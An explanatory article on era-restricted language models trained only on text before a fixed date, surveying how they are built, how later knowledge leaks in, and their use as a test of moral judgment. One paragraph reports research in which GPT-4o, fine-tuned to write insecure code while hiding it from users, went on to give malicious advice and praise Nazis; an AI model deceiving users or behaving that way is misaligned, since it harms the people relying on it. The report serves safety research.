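# Era-restricted language models as a test of how moral judgment generalizes

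## What is an era-restricted model, and what could it show about moral judgment?

An era-restricted language model is an AI system that has learned only from text written before a fixed date. For example, its builders might collect books, newspapers and other documents written up to the end of 1930 and train a model on them from scratch. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the practice is too new to have a settled name, and researchers also call these models vintage, historical, time-locked or historically bounded. Researchers first wanted them for studying forecasting and invention, and for something like conversation with the past. They might also be useful in ethics, because a model that has never read how later generations settled a moral question could show how values learned from one period extend to questions that period left open.

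### Moral questions without an answer key

The reason for wanting an era-restricted model is that companies train present-day AI systems on today's text and correct them by today's standards, yet people ask those systems about matters that nobody has settled. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a survey of research directions, gives two examples: how to act if many humans come to spend most of their time chatting with bots, and how to deal fairly with the economic effects of automation. Other questions may seem settled when they are not. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observes that attitudes on numerous issues have changed within a few decades, and that some moral catastrophes may be going on now.

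One popular proposal is to feed an AI the world's stories and fables and let it generalize from them about good and evil. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried that an AI trained this way on the consensus values of 1700 would have learned that slavery is fine.

One reply is that an AI should be able to move beyond the values it started with. Aaronson mentions AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", in which the AI would predict what people would believe after refining their moral intuitions in a 10,000-year seminar, and adopt those beliefs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) more modestly calls for systems that respond to evolving moral views, and adds that letting an AI's goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. But it could be hard to tell moral progress from unintended drift.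 If a model concludes that some ordinary practice is gravely wrong, it may have reasoned better than the people who trained it, or its training may have gone wrong, and there is no established correct answer to check its conclusion against.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes one way around this, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AIs that reason in different ways (some giving more weight to intuition, some to simplicity), find out which does best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust that one on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning well about checkable questions may not make an AI good at ethics, if ethics depends on starting from the right intuitions.

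The era-restricted test uses a model trained only on text up to a date when moral questions that now have widely accepted answers were still open. For example, a researcher might use a model trained on British text up to the end of 1913, when women could not yet vote for Parliament and people were arguing fiercely about it in print. The researcher asks the model many times, in many wordings, whether women should have the vote, and estimates its stance, meaning the side it takes across all those answers. The researcher then compares that stance with the era baseline, which is the best available estimate of what people in 1913 thought, and with what people later concluded. If the model only reproduces the balance of opinion in its text, the result is informative only about 1913. The result is more interesting if the stance departs from the baseline toward the later view.

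The hoped-for inference has four terms:

> past model : later verdict :: present model : future verdict

The first three are obtainable, but the fourth is missing. If past models trained and questioned in a certain way tend to come close to later moral verdicts, that is some reason to expect present models trained and questioned the same way to come close to future ones. Researchers could also compare two ways of training or questioning past models to see which leads to better answers. This comparison relies less on the analogy because it doesn't require claiming that either method would get future verdicts right.

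People disagree about how far the analogy holds. We may learn little about today's systems from a small model trained on old newspapers. The test also treats the later moral verdict as the right answer, which may be unjustified. On what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the Random Walk Theory in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), values change without any overall direction, and each age approves of the values it happens to hold.

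### Training, cutoffs and post-training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. During training, the model makes these predictions for existing passages, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. Over billions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about what people approve of.

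The same probabilities give a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text, which researchers call its surprisingness. If the model assigns probability *p* to a text that takes up *n* bytes (a byte is about one letter), then

surprisingness = −log₂(*p*) / *n*, in bits per byte.

For a sentence of 100 bytes, even a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 bits per byte means that the model assigns it about a thousandth of the probability. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) applied the measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using talkie, a model of English text from before 1931. Surprisingness rose for events after that date, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure needs care on moral questions, because a model can assign a sentence low probability because of its vocabulary rather than the opinion in it.

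The cutoff is the date after which the builders want no text in the training data. Keeping to it is hard because old books come with library records and later editors' notes. Temporal leakage is information or attitudes from after the cutoff that reach the model by this or any other route.

As *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) acknowledges, training a model only on material from the past avoids anachronism in principle, but it is expensive. Asking an ordinary modern model to pretend that the year is 1913 would be far cheaper, but according to Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, the pretence doesn't hold reliably, particularly where later knowledge bears on a question only through cause and effect. They also note that archives cannot answer new questions, and that living witnesses can, but have lived through everything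 that came afterwards.

This first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about votes for women, it might continue in the style of a suffragist pamphlet or a hostile editorial, or it might add more questions, since all of these are plausible continuations of something printed in 1913. Its continuations express a range of opinions rather than a settled one. To make the model answer questions, developers add post-training, which is further training on examples of instructions and conversations, often with ratings from people or other models.

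This second stage can compromise a moral test because the examples and ratings usually come from the present. *Token and Taboo* raises the related concern that training today's commercial models to be harmless by current norms might hinder them from questioning a norm that deserves it. It gives the example of America in 1850, where it was taboo to say that there is nothing wrong with interracial relationships. An era-restricted model post-trained on modern conversations could pick up modern norms along with the ability to chat, and its enlightened answers would then prove very little about its own moral judgment. Levine and colleagues therefore made the conversational version of talkie without modern chat transcripts or modern instruction data.

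The choice of text in the first stage of training matters for values too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies the effect of adding positive discussion of AI to the training mix, and treats choosing that text as a way to shape a model's dispositions that complements post-training. If that is right, a model trained on pre-1931 print should differ from one trained on the web in its dispositions as well as its knowledge. To see how much of the difference comes from the text, Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin, a model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on present-day web pages.

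### What it means to generalize

Testing an era-restricted model's moral judgment is useful only if the model can do more than repeat opinions it has read. Generalization, which means performing well on cases that differ from those in the training data, makes this possible. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, an article on a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, explains that language models can only produce text based on their training data, and so cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen. This is a fair rule of thumb about facts, but taken strictly it would also mean that the model could only repeat moral opinions it had read.

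A small example comes from programming. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few sample programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then asked for new ones. In one task, they supplied code that enciphers a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and asked for code that deciphers it. The model correctly changed a plus sign to a minus. Its training text neither described a digital computer nor contained the answer, yet the model had connected undoing a shift with subtraction. The achievement is slight, since every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example the model had been given, and the modern models did far better.

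Moral generalization is the counterpart in ethics. It means judging a case that the training text left unsettled by extending what the model learned from settled cases. By 1913 many British women who paid local rates could vote for town councils, and few people objected to taxpayers having a say in how governments spent their money. A model that drew on such facts to conclude that women should have the parliamentary vote would be generalizing, while one that repeated a suffragist leaflet would reach the same conclusion by copying. It is hard to tell from a single answer which the model did, and hardest on the questions that people at the time argued about most.

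Modern models provide some evidence that something like character spreads from narrow training to distant cases. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans described further training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the security holes, and mostly disappeared when they kept the holes but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a naive user, and applied it widely. Evans guesses that narrow training in ethical behaviour would spread in a similar way, but most people in a small survey failed to predict the original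 result, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about how the values of 1913 would extend to new cases.

Generalizing moral judgment also differs from predicting what people will come to think. The preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Max Ghenis, 2026) addresses prediction. A model trained only on text up to 1913 could pass a forecasting test by correctly predicting that women would have the vote by 1950, yet fail a moral test by judging it wrong for them to have it.

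### Where the idea came from

The phrase "vintage language model" comes from Evans, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk by Evans that treats 2024 as the present, imagines models whose training data ends anywhere from 2019 back to 200 AD. His first motive was forecasting. The training data of a 2019 model contains nothing about the pandemic, so researchers could give the model the early evidence and see how well it predicted the following months. Another motive was to test whether models could invent things, such as whether a 1989 model could come up with the web or quantum computing, or a 1600 model could come up with Newton's laws. Evans also wanted to hold conversations with the past, to combine Chinese and Western texts that no scholar of the time could have read together, and to measure how surprising special relativity or Shakespeare's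 plays were when they appeared.

The scientific uses rested on an argument about gold standards, which are examples of high-quality answers that developers can train a system on or grade it against. Evans observed that base models learn to imitate text, not to say true things, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. People can supply it by judging answers, and an algorithm can supply it where the rules are exact, as in a board game. Evans's third source was the historical record, which shows what happened next and which ideas turned out to be good.

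The talk does not discuss moral questions, and its argument changes when applied to them. The historical record shows whether a predicted event took place, and engineers can check whether an invention works. On slavery or voting rights, the record shows what people came to believe, but not whether they were right.

The moral side of the idea has an older and separate history. In March 2007 Yudkowsky published *Archimedes's Chronophone*, a thought experiment about a telephone to ancient Syracuse that transmits ways of thinking rather than words. If a caller tells Archimedes that women should have the vote, he hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because the caller was only repeating what their own culture regards as wise government. A careful philosophical argument fails in the same way if the caller built it to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. Such arguments cannot explain how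 somebody, at some point, turned against slavery without having set out to. The sequel, *Chronophone Motivations*, explains that the purpose is to find ways of thinking that are good to follow without knowing where they lead.

An era-restricted model, if built properly, is in that position, but the person questioning it is not. A prompt that leads the model step by step towards the modern view is the kind of message the chronophone would not transmit, and a test built on such prompts would measure the prompt writer's skill.

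Versions that involve machine learning came later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggested giving models a stream of historical philosophy papers and having them predict each paper's influence on the literature. This is a similar idea, although a paper can be influential without being right. By June 2024, *ProgressGym* had applied historical language models directly to moral change. It assembled text from 1221 to 2022 and 18 models covering successive centuries, so that researchers could try to learn how moral progress works and build AI that keeps up with it. That project looks for a pattern across many periods, while the test described above examines how far the values of a single period extend.

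The people behind vintage models have since discussed values in other contexts. Evans's interview is about the character of present-day systems. In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of talkie's three makers, argued that the pressures that once weeded out harmful cultures have weakened. He also argued that the beliefs of AI systems are becoming a subject of cultural conflict, because whoever controls how a chatbot frames a controversial topic largely sets the default answer. His argument suggests why a test of moral generalization would be worth having, though he wasn't proposing one. If chatbots supply the default answers, how they extend today's values to new questions will affect what people believe.

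Researchers have begun to put moral questions to a model of the past, though with a different aim. Yakura and colleagues had participants guess whether talkie would call various contested situations good, bad or neither, to find out whether the encounter changed how the participants pictured the past. They say explicitly that talking to such a model does not establish what anyone in 1930 believed.

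## Which era-restricted models exist, and how were they made?

Building an era-restricted model requires collecting and cleaning a great deal of old text, and the result is much weaker than today's chatbots. Researchers have therefore measured how well a modern model can imitate a past era instead, but so far the imitation isn't good enough for a test of moral judgment.

### Why pretending is not enough

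Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three modern models to act as though their knowledge ended on some earlier date, and then checked whether they could keep it up. They used three sets of questions:

- 675 questions asked about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is.
- 303 asked for the meaning of a word that had changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
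- 689 asked about something that a later event had altered, without mentioning the event. With a cutoff of 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should say 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021.

The instruction worked 82.5% of the time on facts and 70.0% on word meanings, but only 19.2% on the indirect questions.

Moral questions probably resemble the indirect ones. For example, a researcher might ask a modern model to answer as a Briton of 1913 whether women should have the vote. The century of elections in which women later voted has shaped nearly everything the model has read on the subject, though the question doesn't refer to them.

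Better models and better prompts narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues also tried two models that reason at length before answering, and these succeeded on roughly 48% to 72% of the indirect questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff in one sentence, recall a few relevant facts with their dates, or do both. On a stricter version of the indirect test, their best prompts reached 59% to 71%, depending on the model. But telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning step by step brings up events from after the cutoff. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well be better at pretending.

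But even a modern model that played a Briton of 1913 flawlessly would be of little use here. Its answers would be predictions of what such a person would say, and so an estimate of the era baseline. If they drifted from that baseline towards the modern view, the obvious explanation would be that the model knows the modern view. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

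Another approach is to give the modern model some period text to learn from. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tested this with books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave GPT-4o a passage from one of these books, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to estimate publication dates, then dated each continuation. Its estimates for GPT-4o clustered in the twenty-first century. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between these estimates and those for the real books was 0.310. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help (0.350). The distance was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model the researchers had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

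Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a modest number of examples, did much better. After about 2,000 examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, so the automatic judge could hardly tell its prose from real prose. Underwood and colleagues also had human experts judge the models, using 250 passages on topics that people now understand differently, such as the disease beri-beri (then often blamed on a fungus) or the peoples of distant countries. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers made from these passages, then showed experts four answers to each question, three from models and one from a real book. The experts still identified the real answer 56% of the time. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10%, and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

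In an earlier attempt, experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They found this very hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer ought to be. This is worrying for moral research because even specialists might not notice if a fine-tuned model had a convincing period voice but modern opinions. Fine-tuning is attractive because it cost only $29.50, while training GPT-1914 from scratch would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. But even training from scratch keeps modern opinions out only if the builders date the training texts correctly.

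### Gathering and dating the text

Two large projects have described their methods in some detail. Levine and colleagues built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The training data stops at the end of 1930 because the US public domain extended that far. They used only English texts because checking old documents requires close familiarity with them, and all three researchers are native English speakers.

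The other project is TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, assembled 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards for it, and stopped at the last year before the First World War. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries and most of the rest from the British Library. Records of debates in Parliament make up 0.36%, and London criminal trials 0.07%. The collection has no newspapers to speak of, which is a drawback for a moral test, since people fought over questions like women's suffrage in the press as much as in books. (Whose views are missing from such collections altogether is a larger problem, and a later section deals with it.)

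Most of TypewriterLM's text also dates from between 1800 and 1900, so a model with a 1913 cutoff doesn't quite represent the views of 1913. If its stance on some question looked old-fashioned compared with opinion polls and votes from the last years before the cutoff, the reason might only be that it was trained on far more text from the 1870s than from the 1910s. The same could be true of any model whose builders pool all text up to a cutoff.

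For English books, the year usually comes from the library catalogue. But a journal's catalogue date may be the year of its first issue, which let some much later volumes into TypewriterLM's text. Books in collections without dates are harder to date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Classical Chinese written before 1840, using open collections whose files give a title and at best a dynasty. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. Liang, for example, is both a sixth-century dynasty and a surname, so this rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century. The resulting collection contained almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840 and had twentieth-century material scattered through it.

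Liu then started again, using a modern language model to sort 9,643 books into four groups: those written before 1840, those written later, modern scholarly editions, and those it could not place. Liu gave the model each book's title, library category, length and first 160 characters. The model supplied only the labels, so none of its own prose entered the collection. Liu kept another 5,291 texts from Buddhist and Daoist canons without re-dating them, and calls this the weakest step. After Liu removed duplicates, 12,262 of the 14,934 books remained.

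Checking dates against the text itself is also tricky. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918 and found that a mention of a later year doesn't always mean the text is too recent. A scanned encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. Other late years really were in the original texts, such as the 1968 end date of a loan agreed in 1908 and the 1953 setting of a comic story from 1905. Hobbyists with less time can throw away whatever they can't date. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, did this for a small pre-1900 model and was completely sure of the year for only about 5,300 books from Project Gutenberg, a large free library of old texts.

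### Transcribing the scans

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training text had to be transcribed from paper. The usual tool is optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts scanned images into text. It is less accurate with faded ink, narrow columns and unusual layouts. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the word "everything" came out as "everytliinff".

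Levine and colleagues measured how much this harms a model. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts, using the same amount of computation, and compared their average results on 63 tests. Models trained on conventional OCR text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning rules that fix or delete common kinds of garbled text raised this to about 70%.

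Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems that understand both images and text read the pages more accurately, but sometimes insert modern facts into the old documents, which defeats the purpose of an era-restricted model. They are therefore developing their own OCR system for historical text.

Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem mostly by being selective. They kept a Harvard book only if its OCR quality score was above 92, both as first scanned and after later processing, and a British Library page only if its score was above 80. They rejoined words that the software had split, and dropped fragments full of capitals or symbols, as well as short fragments from the Harvard books. The resulting collection is cleaner but probably leans towards well-printed books on good paper. Cheap pamphlets, which carried a good deal of moral argument, are more likely to be excluded.

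Average error rates can hide how bad the worst pages are. In a sample that Kocur corrected by hand, the software got only 0.68% of characters wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the sampled passages were beyond correction. Such errors make moral tests harder to interpret, because a model's muddled answer about colonial rule may come from its values or from the thousands of garbled pages it was trained on.

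### Filtering, tokenizing and training

The next step is to remove text that is too modern. For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for short sequences of words that don't belong in the period, and used it to discard whole documents. It missed some modern text, and talkie can give a little information about the Second World War. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete specific kinds of added text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits.

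Drawing up a list of forbidden words requires some knowledge of the period. Kocur considered "stalin" as a sign of later text, but it appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. "Polish People's Republic" also looked safe, but the phrase appeared in political agitation from 1905 to 1907, decades before the communist state of that name. This kind of mistake could be particularly harmful in moral research. A careless filter might remove writing by people who were ahead of their time because it contains words that only later became common. The model would then seem to show that nobody in the period could have thought such things.

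Builders also remove duplicates, since old books exist in many scans and reprints. Liu removed 1,388 books and Kocur removed 418 documents. Two editions of one work can both remain if their spelling or scanning errors differ enough. Kocur worries mainly that duplicates may put the same text in both the training set and the test set.

Builders then need a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. One borrowed from a modern model would have a vocabulary that reflects modern text. Luo and colleagues instead made their own, with 32,000 tokens drawn from their historical collection. Liu treated each Chinese character as a token, which gave 27,850 tokens. Twentieth-century editors had added the punctuation to Liu's texts, so the 1840 cutoff applies only to the wording.

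Pretraining, the first stage of training, works much as it does for any language model, except that the supply of old text is limited. Kocur cites a widely used estimate that a given amount of computation is best spent training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Talkie has exactly that ratio, with 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5 distinct tokens per parameter, so Luo and colleagues trained on the collection 2.59 times, for roughly 140 billion tokens in all. Liu trained on the Chinese books almost five times. Repetition helps, but Kocur found that making the Polish models larger helped about twice as much as training on the text a second time.

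Levine and colleagues trained talkie's modern twin on FineWeb, a standard collection of web pages. None of the other projects described here seems to have built such a closely matched comparison model. Kocur compares the Polish models with two modern ones, including one of similar size, but other people had built those for other purposes.

The base model then goes through post-training. Both large teams made their own post-training material from period books, though with some help from modern AI systems.

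Small models of this kind are now cheap to train. Constantin spent about $80 on computing, Kocur spent about $104 on a whole series, and Liu's final training run took 21 hours on a single high-end chip. A research group could afford to train several models that differ only in, say, whether the training texts include suffragist writing, and compare the results. Underwood and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, using fine-tuning, to estimate how a group of writers changed attitudes to marriage. It is unclear whether models this small can hold anything worth calling a moral view.

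### The models

The table lists the main models. Most figures for the English models come from Luo and colleagues, who compared several of them, and from the *GPT-1905* model card. The token count for GPT-1900 comes from its file name.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Language | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13B | 260B tokens | English | Base model, conversational model and modern twin are public |
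| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24B | 54B tokens | English | Base and conversational models are public |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 | 4B each | 80B tokens | English | Announced; release still to come in May 2026 |
| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | 3.29B | About 40B tokens | English | Public |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29B | About 22B tokens | English | Public |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | Up to 1.2B | 90 GB of London texts from 1800 on | English | Public |
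| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.77B | 26.5B tokens | English | Code and data are public |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34B | British texts from 1837 on | English | Public |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 0.98B | 1.28B characters | Classical Chinese | Release promised in October 2026 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 0.05B to 0.35B | 6.7B tokens | Polish | Models, text and code are public |
| Finance models | Every year from 2000 to 2024 | Up to 4B | About 100B tokens per year | English | Several teams have published papers |

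In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a much larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September, their announcement still described it as forthcoming, and Liu's October account of the field mentions only the 13-billion-parameter talkie. According to the talkie-lm page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they have released only the base model, the conversational version and the modern twin. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

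Economic historians at Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B. Göttlich and colleagues report that its models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their periods more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, and promise documentation soon. SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the project's page, listed the data and models as due for future release in May 2026. Daily.dev adds that the team plans special access rules for sensitive historical content. Luo and colleagues tested four other era-restricted models alongside their own, but not Ranke-4B, so most of the information now available about it comes from its builders.

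TypewriterLM came out in 2026, and Luo and colleagues have already released a second version. They say they have released all the associated resources, but Wilkowski (2026) reported in October, in the Polish commentary *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, that the two sets of post-training examples were not publicly available. Anyone studying the model's moral answers would want to read those examples to see whether it was trained directly on any of those answers.

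### Which models suit a moral test

A useful model for this test must have a training cutoff before people settled the moral question and be able to follow an argument about it. Researchers also need access to the base model to check whether a stance was there before post-training. Very few models meet all these conditions.

At present, talkie is the best choice for most questions. It is the most capable of the public models, its training text includes newspapers and court decisions, and it has a modern twin for comparison. If both models fail to identify what is wrong with an argument for segregation, talkie's historical training text is probably not the cause. Its 1930 cutoff suits questions that were open between the wars, such as colonial rule, racial segregation or the criminal punishment of homosexuality. The cutoff is too late for women's suffrage, which Britain and the United States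 had accepted by then.

For that question TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, is the better choice. Luo and colleagues were also unusually strict about keeping modern wording out of the answers used in post-training. But the model is weaker and has no counterpart trained on modern text. Any difference between its answers and talkie's to the same question would be hard to interpret, because the two models differ in size, sources and training as well as cutoff date.

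Ranke-4B could solve this problem if it becomes available. Its five versions are the same size but have different cutoffs, from just before the First World War to just after the Second. A change in stance between the 1933 and 1946 versions would therefore be easier to attribute to the text of those years. According to SourcePulse, the team also tries to interfere as little as possible with the moral judgments the models learn in pretraining. StoriesLM, a family of models trained on American newspapers with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, covers a similar period in smaller steps. However, its models have only 110 million parameters each and are encoders, which are built to analyse text rather than write it, so researchers could not ask them to explain their judgments.

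The smaller models are mainly useful for trying out methods. TimeCapsuleLLM only continues text, and it identified no historical events correctly in Luo and colleagues' test, so anything it wrote about the Poor Law would be weak evidence of moral judgment. GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 are somewhat stronger. Lüshi-1840 and Wieszcz-XIX are also small, but they show that the method works outside English. Researchers might one day use such models to compare how different moral traditions extend to the same new case.

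Slavery is the example people usually give first, as Aaronson did when he imagined an AI trained on the values of 1700, but none of the English models in the table allows a proper test on it. All of them have cutoffs after 1865, when the United States abolished slavery, so their training data probably includes a good deal about how the debate over slavery ended. Lüshi-1840 is the only model with an earlier cutoff, and it was trained on Classical Chinese. A proper test would need a new English model with a cutoff in the eighteenth century, which would have far less printed text to learn from. TypewriterLM's collection reaches back to 1700, but most of it comes from after 1800.

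Economists built the finance models so that a model asked to predict the 2010 stock market would not have been trained on text about it. Luo and colleagues describe families with a new cutoff every year from 2000 to 2024, and Kocur mentions another, TiMaGPT, with twelve models covering 2011 to 2022. Their weakness for moral questions is that they cover so little time. Few moral disputes have been settled since 2000, and those that seem settled may not stay so. Still, a model with a 2000 cutoff could be asked about same-sex marriage, which no country then performed. Recent text is also plentiful and often reliably dated, and much of it was never on paper, so garbled scans are less of a problem. It is also much closer to the text today's AI systems are trained on, so results from these models might be easier to apply to those systems than results from a model with a 1913 cutoff.

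## How can one tell whether later knowledge has leaked in?

The builders who searched hardest for later text in their own era-restricted models all found some. Such leakage is a serious problem for a moral test. If a model with a 1913 cutoff answers that women should have the vote, it may have extended principles from period text or picked up the answer from something written in 1950.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new language models, says later knowledge could leak into talkie through later text that slips into the training collection or through modern models that help with fine-tuning. Yakura and colleagues add that the cutoff must hold for the whole system people use, including any search tools, instructions and safety filters around the model. In their view, asking the model whether it has later knowledge can't show whether the cutoff holds, so researchers should list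 every component and then test the assembled system.

### Later text in old collections

Some late volumes entered TypewriterLM's training text because the catalogue listed them under the year their series began. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to such volumes. In one, the model generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. The source was probably a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. In the other, an earlier version of the model generated a statement that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. That probably came from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Luo and colleagues have not yet traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. They plan to use a finer filter.

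Checking other records can sometimes reveal leaks that a document's listed date does not. Kocur looked up 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries and found 13 scans from collections that lend out modern copyrighted editions. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

A document with the right date can still contain later writing. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from a 1960 edition. To remove such writing, Liu deleted each paragraph that named a later reign, a modern scholar or a publisher, which cut 2.1 million characters from 797 books. Almost none of those names remained afterwards, but as Liu points out, this only confirms that the rules ran. Liu therefore searched for signs of later writing that the rules had not used, and found that they had missed 2,741 notes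 by the 1924 editor of a medical classic, prefaces from the 1840s, and at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840.

Translations are easy to overlook. Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The library had classified works by literary period, which did not show when they were translated. The 90 documents make up only 0.04% of the text, or 0.38% if one counts every work whose author or translator lived past 1918. But a translator in the 1930s may have chosen different words for race, class and sex than one in 1890, so translations deserve more attention in a moral test than their share of the text suggests.

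The library stamps and catalogue numbers that Luo and colleagues deleted are easier to deal with because their wording hardly varies. Even so, TimeCapsuleLLM still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such marks probably do little harm to a moral test, since they contain no opinions.

Talkie's classifier, which searches for language that doesn't belong to the period, missed a good deal of later text. Knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, the economic programme he began in 1933, clearly leaked into an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters. Some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany, also leaked into the 13-billion-parameter version. Levine and colleagues print an exchange in which talkie names Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three laws he signed. They are developing better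 classifiers but give no figure for how much later text the present one catches.

Kocur reported that the Polish filter and the other checks removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the cleaning and in none afterwards. But a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920 got past the automatic rules, and Kocur found it only by reading documents that the rules had nearly flagged. A book can easily pass this kind of filter if it avoids modern words and recent dates.

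### Help from modern AI

Modern AI can introduce later knowledge even when every source document is old. So Levine and colleagues did not use modern transcription systems for talkie's text, which left more garbled words in it.

Post-training is harder to protect from later knowledge. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie's base model on pairs of instructions and responses made from period reference books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. To make talkie follow instructions better, they then generated prompts for a range of tasks, such as summarizing a document or answering a direct question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, judged talkie's responses, and the training made the preferred ones more probable. On a separate set of prompts, the judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally,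 they generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and trained talkie on a selection of them to make its conversation smoother.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a modern judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of listicles, the list-style articles common on the web. Presumably the judge preferred answers laid out as lists, and talkie learned that preference from the ratings alone. Levine and colleagues hope that era-restricted models will eventually be good enough to judge instead.

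Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. They built each response from a pre-1913 passage, and every word and number in the response had to appear in that passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program threw out any response that broke the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

Luo and colleagues' smaller set has 1,000 single exchanges. Claude Opus wrote the instructions to fit the historical responses, and human reviewers checked them for later knowledge. Luo and colleagues also added 30 longer dialogues. Half of these come from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the responses copied word for word from the speeches. For their larger set, of 287,860 examples, they trained TypewriterLM's own base model to write the instructions.

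The rule worked fairly well. Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely. On 376 requests suited to a historical model, an AI judge preferred the TypewriterLM trained on the smaller set 46.5% of the time, and the one trained on the larger set 42.0% of the time. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the rule may have lowered the quality of its answers more than these figures show.

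A more serious weakness for moral research is that the rule restricts vocabulary but not opinions. The words in a 1910 sentence saying that women should not vote can also be used to say that they should. Luo and colleagues also used modern AI to rank the candidate examples by quality and keep the best. If the AI gave lower ranks to passages that are offensive by today's standards, the remaining examples would lean towards views acceptable today, even though their vocabulary predates 1913. Luo and colleagues don't report checking for this.

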